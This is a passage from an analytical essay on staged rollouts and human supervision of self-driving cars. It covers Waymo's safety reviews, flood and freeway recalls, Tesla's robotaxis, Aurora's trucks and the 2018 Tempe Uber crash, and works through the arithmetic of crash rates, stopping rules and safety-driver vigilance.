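| Driving | Avoiding crashes in simulated emergencies; predicted crash rate; obeying traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries; blocking traffic or getting stranded |
| Engineering | Hazards throughout the system; cybersecurity; whether each part meets its requirements |
| Handling problems | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause; unresolved risks, with deadlines; monitoring of cars already on the road |

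Waymo predicts the crash rate by combining real and simulated crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service. Reviewers compare this prediction with a human benchmark at each level of severity and check whether the new version does worse than the previous one.

Each method has a specialist who proposes targets and reports results. A steering committee of senior staff then drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, so some of the people who judge whether a car is ready are also responsible for getting it to customers.

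The board also decides how the release will happen. It can leave dense fog out of the operating conditions, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a less familiar city, or send new software to part of the fleet first. After launch, engineers on call day and night can take some or all of the cars off the road.

Waymo doesn't publish the numerical targets in these reviews or its whole safety case. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) call their account of the safety case, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can learn that Waymo predicts crashes, but not how many predicted crashes would make it delay a launch. A separate team inside Waymo writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

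None of the twelve criteria is a formal gate, so a car can miss a target and still win approval. Requiring a car to meet every target would hold back many good releases because of noise in the tests. If a safe car had a 90% chance of meeting each target, and the results were independent, it would meet all twelve only 28% of the time. But the more freedom the board has to weigh good results against bad ones, the easier it is for executives who want to launch to justify doing so. Waymo could reduce this danger by making a few of the most serious criteria mandatory and using judgement for the rest.

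Waymo sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has been enough to block a deployment. But outsiders can't see the targets, so they can't check how often the board has overridden a bad result.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla had a safety monitor in the car when it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced the removal of the monitors in January 2026, but the change took months. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that outside tracking data did not point to a fully unmonitored Austin service until August. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) called the progress slow.

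The rollout then sped up. Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It drove much further without monitors in those roughly six weeks than in the previous six months.

On 3 September Tesla also introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at an invitation-only event in Austin. Public rides began shortly afterwards and expanded to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla had 45 Cybercabs authorised in Texas at the launch. By mid-November it had 773 registered there, including 200 added in a single day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

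Tesla started with monitors, then reduced their number, then removed them, and it introduced the new car in one city first. But it had barely finished removing the monitors in Austin when it changed the vehicle and began expanding the fleet rapidly. If crashes had become more common that autumn, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the missing monitors, the new car, the new streets or more miles.

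If a problem appears in the Cybercab, Tesla also can't add a safety driver, because the car has no steering wheel. It can do that in a driverless Model Y and keep testing on the same streets. With the Cybercab, it would have to park the cars or test the software in another model. After the launch, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the vehicle met federal safety standards, and Tesla got more time to respond, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report.

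### Aurora puts an observer in the front seat

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the trucks didn't need one, citing a safety case with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Aurora agreed anyway and moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front.

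The observer was not a safety driver, although this looked like a return to supervised testing. An Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers didn't intervene while the truck was driving itself. They were there to watch, and to help if it pulled over, as it might in the rain, for example, because Aurora hadn't yet validated its system for wet weather. Having the observer in front therefore did little for safety, unless he would have grabbed the wheel in an emergency despite his instructions.

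In July 2026 Aurora launched new trucks, built by International, without an observer. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that a roadside-assistance worker sometimes rides in the back. Aurora completed a safety case for the trucks before launch, and an outside firm, Edge Case, had recently reviewed Aurora's safety case. The same month, PACCAR's chief executive said his company didn't yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026).

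Aurora needed PACCAR's trucks, so PACCAR could impose a condition that Aurora thought unnecessary. A manufacturer risks its own reputation and money, so it can be a useful check on a software developer in a hurry. But the condition applied only to PACCAR's trucks, and Aurora could go ahead with another manufacturer's.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car instead of stopping it. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt.

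According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect rather than a withdrawal from service. Waymo owned all the cars and had already applied the restrictions, but it was still developing a permanent fix.

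Despite the restrictions, online videos in May showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) names only Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. Waymo had previously believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

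Weather restrictions protect people only if the company can predict which streets will flood. Until Waymo fixed the software, a car that came to an unexpected flood might still drive into it. Suspending the whole service in bad weather is much cruder, but it doesn't depend on that prediction.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo had already used rainfall to illustrate how the same permitted operating conditions can involve different risks in different cities. But a safety driver could spend months in San Antonio without encountering a flood. No company can wait for every rare event to happen in every new city, so it has to recreate some on a track or give the car a cautious rule. A rule to stop at any water of unknown depth would have prevented the San Antonio accident, though it would also leave some cars blocking the road in front of puddles.

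### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said that higher speeds make freeway crashes more severe and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Dave Cortese, a California state senator, warned that the company was taking "a tremendous risk" in its ambition to grow quickly.

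Construction zones caused trouble within six months.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into freeway works in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
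| 8 June | | Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| 11 November | | The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

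The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those in November from Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Popa reports that freeway rides returned in late July, a month after Waymo resumed freeway driving according to the filing. The cars may have first driven on freeways without paying passengers.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents in May, some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and some had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The June update was supposed to correct both problems and make a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

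None of the construction-zone incidents caused a collision or an injury. But the DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because, despite the earlier restriction and fixes, they kept entering places where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

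Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It told Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that it continued testing on freeways "with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". It thus returned to the safety-driver step for freeways while keeping its driverless service on city streets. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo also filed two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

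Waymo was fairly good at stopping its freeway service in the spring but much worse at judging when to restart it. After April it improved how the cars handled closures, but in May they got in between the cones. After June it had a broader software fix, but in November three cars entered another closure. A few quiet months had evidently not been enough to show that the fix worked. The section on sample sizes explains why such a period can be such weak evidence.

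When Waymo paused freeway rides in May, it did not tell the public the details of the incidents that led to the pause, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Those details came out in the June recall filing.

### What makes the steps safer

Small steps limit how much goes wrong before the company can react. Let λ be the number of dangerous mistakes per mile, m the miles the fleet drives per day, and d the days between the first mistake and the moment the cars stop. The expected number of further mistakes is

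λ·m·d

Take a fault that causes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, and a company that needs a day to stop its cars.

| Fleet, at 200 miles per car per day | Average time until the first mistake | Further mistakes before the cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 10 days | 0.1 |
| 5,000 cars | 2.4 hours | 10 |

The large fleet finds the fault much sooner than a small one, but makes about ten more mistakes in the process. Companies are impatient to expand because they learn more slowly from a small fleet.

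The formula treats mistakes as independent, but in practice they come in clusters. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, as three did on US 101. Within a single day in May, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes, so a day is a slow response time for this kind of fault. A company could instead have its cars automatically avoid a stretch of freeway as soon as one of them enters a closed lane there, and let a person decide when the cars can use that stretch again.

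Stopping rules work best when the company writes them down before it has anything to lose by following them. Waymo, for example, could have decided in advance that if a car drove into deep water, it would suspend service during heavy rain in every city with a similar flood risk until the permanent fix was ready. Following that rule on 20 April would have been expensive, but it might have kept the Atlanta cars out of the water a month later. It is just as important to have a rule for restarting, which should set out the tests the new software must take and the results it must achieve before passengers return.

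Each step also needs to be similar enough to the previous one for the evidence to still apply. Suppose a car has 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and that safety monitors prevent none of them. The company removes the monitors in the suburbs first, while monitored cars still drive the same number of miles in both places. The unmonitored cars have 2 crashes per million miles and the monitored ones have 4, so removing the monitors seems to have halved the crash rate. If the company then removes them downtown as well, the unmonitored cars there will have 6 crashes per million miles, three times the rate it saw in the suburbs.

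Changing one thing at a time is therefore the safest approach, though it is slow. But in November 2025 Waymo opened freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix together, and it also extended its Bay Area service into San Jose over the following weeks.

Finally, the company must be able to withdraw the cars. Waymo can restrict its fleet within hours because it owns every car, and Webb and colleagues point out that a company selling cars to the public doesn't have this control. Tesla is about to give up some of this control, because it has invited selected customers to buy Cybercabs, with the first deliveries planned for December. Tesla could presumably disable the driving software if it found a dangerous fault, but that would be a harder decision than parking its own fleet for a week, because it would leave the owners with cars that nobody can drive.

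### What makes it harder to stop

Stopping costs more with each step of the rollout. If each car earns $200 a day, a company loses $10,000 a day by parking 50 cars and $1 million a day by parking 5,000. A fault is also more dangerous in a larger fleet, so stopping may still be worth it. But the company bears all of the lost revenue and only part of the harm, so it is likely to wait for stronger evidence than it should.

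Money already spent can also distort the decision. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the company had been aiming for freeways since the project began in 2009. Waymo couldn't recover what it had spent on them by 2026, whether or not the cars went back in the summer, so that spending should have played no part in the decision. But managers who have spent years asking for money find it hard to announce that the result isn't ready. Outsiders can't tell whether this affected Waymo.

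Launch dates put pressure on a company to take the next step before the evidence from the current one is in. Aurora planned to start running trucks without observers in the second quarter of 2026 and to have 200 on the road by the end of the year, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that a Morgan Stanley analyst called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" in showing that the technology was ready to sell. Koopman warned about this kind of investor milestone.

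Still, Aurora launched about three weeks late and was far behind on the number of trucks. In early December it had just over 20 built or in the fleet and planned to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investment page. Musk's announcement in January also came about seven months before the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. A missed date can be a sign that somebody inside the company was able to say no. Waymo's target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 will be harder to reach without freeways, so it has a reason to return to them soon.

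Software updates cause a different problem, because they change the car partway through a step. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles with ten versions of the software, the latest version may have driven only 10 million of them. Miles from earlier versions are still useful if the new version drives much like the old one, and Waymo counts them on that basis. But a small change can matter a lot. For instance, an update that gives more weight to avoiding a stopped vehicle may also make the car more willing to swerve between cones.

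The ability to update every car quickly is valuable in an emergency. Waymo got its construction-zone fix to all its driverless cars in 13 days. An update with a new fault could spread just as fast, so a careful company sends each update to a few cars first and watches them before updating the rest. This is hardest to do when the fleet is parked and losing money until it gets the update.

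## Human supervision: what a safety driver or remote operator catches

For much of a staged rollout, a person must catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone. A safety driver has to notice a problem, judge that the car won't deal with it, decide to take over, and then brake or steer in time. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, she catches about 96% of the mistakes. To catch 99% of them, she would have to get each step right about 99.75% of the time.

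It can be harder for a safety driver to judge whether the car will respond to a hazard than to notice the hazard. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 30 mph. To stop gently, it should start braking about 120 feet away. In an emergency, a driver could still stop it from about 38 feet. The car covers the distance between those two points in 1.9 seconds, so the safety driver has less than two seconds to realise that it isn't going to brake and to press the pedal herself. If she takes over at the first doubt, she will interrupt many stops that the car would have made without trouble, but if she waits until she is sure, she may not have enough room to stop.

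### How a good safety driver hides bad software

Let f be the number of critical failures per million miles, meaning failures that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let c be the share of them that the safety driver catches. The crash rate that everybody sees is then

f × (1 − c)

Software with one critical failure every 10,000 miles has 100 per million miles. If safety drivers catch 99% of them, the fleet has one crash per million miles. In 2022, American drivers had 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, so the fleet looks about three times as safe as people, assuming its crashes are the kind that police record. Without the safety drivers, it would have 100 crashes per million miles, about thirty times the human figure.

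| Critical failures per million miles | Share caught | Crashes per million miles with a safety driver | Crashes per million miles without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

These three fleets have identical crash records under supervision, but only the last would be safer than human drivers without it. A company that knows only its supervised crash rate can't tell which of the three it has.

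The formula leaves out crashes that supervisors cause. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport safety board's report on a fatal Uber crash, mentions an earlier crash in which an Uber safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. According to Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry*, a Waymo car crashed after its safety driver fell asleep and accidentally switched the system off. Removing the safety driver prevents crashes like these, but it improves safety only if the software can drive safely without supervision.

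### Watching a car that rarely fails

Norman Mackworth studied this kind of work in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour, and more than one in four after that.

A safety driver has more to look at than a blank clock and more at stake, but she also has a machine that usually does the job for her. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system looked for faults. They had to step in when it missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than people whose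 system alternated between more and less reliable. People did well when watching the system was their only task.

That last result is encouraging for a company whose safety drivers only supervise the car. It is a bad sign for a company that also asks them to take notes, and a worse one for a company whose drivers entertain themselves on the job.

Research on takeover times mostly measures how quickly people respond when the car tells them to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they had been busy with something else. People respond faster when they see danger. But a safety driver often gets no request to take over, because the most dangerous failures are those the software doesn't detect.

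Professional safety drivers seem to be quick when they do respond. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed the takeover reports that companies testing in California had filed with the state and found an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds. Reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues read as a sign of growing trust. However, the companies measured these times themselves, and the figures exclude cases where the safety driver failed to take over.

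The NTSB reviewed decades of such research and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they miss more failures when failures are rare. If a safety driver covers 100 miles in a shift and the car has one critical failure every 1,000 miles, she will face one every two weeks. At one every 10,000 miles, she will face one about every five months, and at one every million miles, only one in 40 years of work. She is very unlikely to watch the road equally closely in all three cases.

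The failures that remain may also be harder to catch. Engineers tend to fix common and obvious failures first, which leaves unusual ones that nobody has practised for. A safety driver who has seen the car handle a thousand cyclists correctly also has good reason to assume it will handle the next one.

So safety drivers may catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. If a company cuts its software's critical failures from 100 to 10 per million miles, but its safety drivers slip from catching 99% of them to 90%, its crash rate doesn't change. If they slip to 80%, the crash rate doubles. A company in that position might reasonably remove its safety drivers sooner, but only if it has measured how well the software does without them.

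### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a set route, with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and its cabin camera.

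| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
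| 1.5 | Classifies her as unknown and partly in the way, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer round her, and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

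The software detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before it registered an emergency. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known direction.

In the worst emergencies, Uber was relying almost entirely on the safety driver. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second when it detected an emergency that required hard braking, because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the safety driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make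 the crash less severe.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. But when Thatcham, a British research centre, staged the scene on a track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

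An attentive safety driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB estimates that a driver watching the road could have braked hard as late as 1.9 seconds after that and still stopped in time. This estimate is cautious because it allows for the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car travels only about half as far in that time as one that keeps its speed.

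Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found no sign that tiredness, drugs or inexperience played a part. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

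### What Uber knew about its safety drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one at the wheel and one taking notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Uber told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

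Every Uber car had a camera pointing at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding so many violations in so few checks should have prompted Uber to check everyone. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

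Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed seven executives. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained. He wanted Uber to go back to two people per car. Fortune (2018) reports that The Information published the email and checked its claims with current and former employees.

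Miller also wrote that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and that safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. At one takeover every two miles, there would have been 7,500 takeovers for each collision. If every collision was a software failure that the safety driver missed, and one takeover in a hundred prevented a crash, safety drivers would have been catching almost 99% of critical failures. Without them, the cars would have hit something about every 200 miles. If only one takeover in a thousand prevented a crash, safety drivers would have been catching 88%, and unsupervised cars would have gone about 1,800 miles between collisions. The software would be much safer in the second case, but the number of takeovers isn't enough to determine which case is right.

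Uber's official records list 37 crashes and other incidents with the software driving in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller's email described about 14 incidents in February alone, but he may have included scrapes during manual driving or minor damage that never reached the list.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light supervision of testing. The board doesn't decide who is legally to blame.

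Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

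Uber was never charged. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it again put two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted the driver's supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift at the wheel and had to take a break after two. Uber had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber could have taken most of these measures before the crash, since none required a scientific breakthrough. It had saved on supervision to test more cars, so a company's eagerness to make progress can weaken the safeguard meant to keep testing safe.

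### Sixteen crashes with somebody at the wheel

Eight years later, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which carries passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 6 May, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin by a fleet of about 200 cars. Videos of the crashes show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

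The Next Web also noted that a safety driver was at the wheel in all 16 crashes. The drivers reportedly tried to intervene in only one, and Avride declined to explain why they hadn't in the other 15. It told Carrier Management (2026) that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users had set off many of them.

Avride's list of crashes doesn't show that its safety drivers were useless, because it contains only the failures that nobody caught in time. If the drivers had prevented 1,600 other crashes, they would have caught 99% of critical failures, and the list would look the same. To estimate the share they caught, outsiders would need Avride's records of takeovers and near misses, which the company used in its own review.

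Avride gave a partial explanation in August, when it recalled the software on 223 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could veer or merge into the next lane so suddenly that the safety driver had "inadequate time to intervene". If so, paying closer attention wouldn't have helped much. Even a driver with her hands near the wheel notices a swerve only once it starts, which is too late to keep the car from hitting a vehicle a few feet away.

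That explains the sideways crashes better than it explains the others, because a stationary object partly blocking the lane or a line of stopped traffic is usually visible for several seconds. A safety driver might still intervene too late because she expects the car to brake and gives it a moment, as in the example of the stopped van.

Avride said that updates between January and March had already fixed the sudden lane changes, and that they had reached every car by late April. In July it began adding a collision warning for the safety driver. The warning could give her more time, but only if the software detects the other vehicle, and she is needed most when it doesn't.

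### Customers as supervisors

Companies that sell driver assistance rely on untrained customers to do what Vasquez was paid to do after three weeks of training. No employer limits these customers' hours, and they can use the system when they are tired after a night shift or distracted by children arguing in the back.

NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of about eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data on the last few seconds of 11 crashes, and none of those drivers tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before impact. Tesla's sensors generally registered their hands on the wheel. A driver can hold the wheel without watching the road, so a system that checks only for hands may not detect inattention such as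 that of the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, who was looking for his phone.

Again, these are only the crashes that people failed to prevent, so they don't show how many others people did prevent. Customers also have some advantages over staff. Their own lives are at risk, they often know the road, and they rarely supervise for a whole working day. I know of no study that compares the share of failures the two groups catch on the same roads with the same software.

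A company can do more about poor supervision by its safety drivers than by its customers. It can put a second employee in a test car, review the recordings and dismiss drivers who watch television. With customers, it can fit a camera that tracks their eyes and switch the system off if they keep looking away, but that annoys people who bought the system in order to relax. The company also pays wages for every mile its safety drivers supervise, while customers supervise for free and some pay to use the system. It therefore has little financial reason to stop relying on customers.

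### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

Once a car has no safety driver, a remote operator in an office may be the nearest person who can help. A stuck car sends a request for help, and the operator might suggest a way round an obstacle. The software can accept or reject the suggestion, and it keeps avoiding collisions as the car moves. At most robotaxi companies, remote operators don't watch each car continuously, ready to brake.

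This arrangement can catch only failures that the car detects. It helps when a car stops in front of a confusing set of cones, but it wouldn't have helped Herzberg. Uber's software did not register the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for any remote operator to understand the scene and respond. For sudden failures that the car doesn't detect, c is close to zero once the safety driver is gone, however many people work in the remote centre.

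Tesla also lets remote operators drive. It told lawmakers that operators may do so only below 10 mph, and that remote driving lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). In the first two remote-driving crashes to become public, both in Austin, cars hit a metal fence and a construction barricade. In a third, in Houston in May 2026, a remote operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). By late November there were five such crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla. In at least four of them, the car had stopped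 or couldn't go on before the remote operator took over.

A remote driver sees the street through cameras, after a delay, and can't feel the car move. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, researcher Noah Goodall said the Austin crashes raised questions about how much the operators could see and how long the delay was. With a half-second delay, a car moves about 1.5 feet at 2 mph, 6.6 feet at 9 mph and 33 feet at 45 mph before the remote driver sees where it is. Tesla's speed limit therefore makes a serious crash much less likely, but it doesn't prevent minor ones, and a car can badly hurt a small child even at walking pace.

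A safety monitor was in the car in both Austin crashes, so two people could have stopped the car. If two supervisors each miss 10% of failures independently, they both miss only 1%. But a monitor who has just asked for expert help will naturally assume that the expert can see the fence. The two are then likely to make the same mistake, so the second person adds much less safety than they would if the mistakes were independent.

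Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving on the road. In the same letter, quoted by Electrek, Waymo said specially trained staff can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that it had used this only in training. Motorhead found no mention of a remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. That is expected, since these companies' remote staff don't drive, and it doesn't show that their approach is safer overall. A car that waits for someone to collect it may block an ambulance. Comparing this approach with Tesla's would require knowing how often Tesla's remote operators drive without hitting anything, which Tesla doesn't publish.

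### Replaying what the safety driver prevented

Supervised miles can still show how software would do on its own, through the simulated replays of takeovers described earlier. If C is the number of real crashes over m million miles and S is the number of crashes in the replays, the estimated crash rate without a safety driver is

(C + S) / m

Waymo's 2020 safety data cover about 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 real collisions and minor contacts, or about 3 per million miles. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers hadn't taken over, which added 29 events and raised the rate to 7.7. The real events were therefore fewer than half of those the software would probably have had on its own. Waymo didn't expect any of the 47 to cause severe injuries, and its count included very light contacts that no driver would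 report to the police.

The estimate depends heavily on how simulated road users behave. Suppose a car starts to pull out in front of a van and the safety driver stops it. The replay ends in a crash if the simulated van carries on exactly as the real one did, but not if its driver brakes at once. A company could run every replay both ways and publish the range. If 100 takeovers led to 12 crashes when nobody reacted and 3 when everybody reacted well, the company shouldn't report only the 3, because the true number would probably lie somewhere in between.

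The simulator also has to invent what the sensors would have detected after the takeover, because the real car went somewhere else. Engineers can easily make these readings cleaner than real ones. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran newer software through a simulation of the scene. The new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong and had changed the software to deal with it. The result was good evidence that they had fixed that fault, but very weak evidence about faults they didn't expect.

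Replays also miss failures that nobody noticed. If a car drifts into an empty lane, there is no crash and perhaps no takeover to replay, though on another day a motorcyclist might have been in that lane. Companies can search their recordings for near misses, but they have to know what to look for. Safety drivers can also hide failures by switching to manual before difficult roadworks. The software then never faces the roadworks, so a replay that starts at the takeover has to simulate nearly the whole encounter.

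The best way to test a company's simulated replays is to compare the crash rate they predict with the actual rate once the safety drivers are gone. Suppose the replays predict 2 crashes per million miles, but the cars have 12 crashes in their first two million driverless miles on the same roads, instead of the expected 4. The company should then stop trusting its simulator, and probably put the safety drivers back while it finds out why the prediction was wrong. Outsiders can make the same comparison only if the company published its prediction beforehand.

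## How many miles it takes to learn that a vehicle is unsafe

Once a company removes the safety drivers, it can compare its predicted crash rate with the real one, but a comparison over only a few miles proves very little. A car that has injury crashes at ten times the human rate would still have a 69% chance of driving its first 10,000 miles without one.

### Counting clean miles

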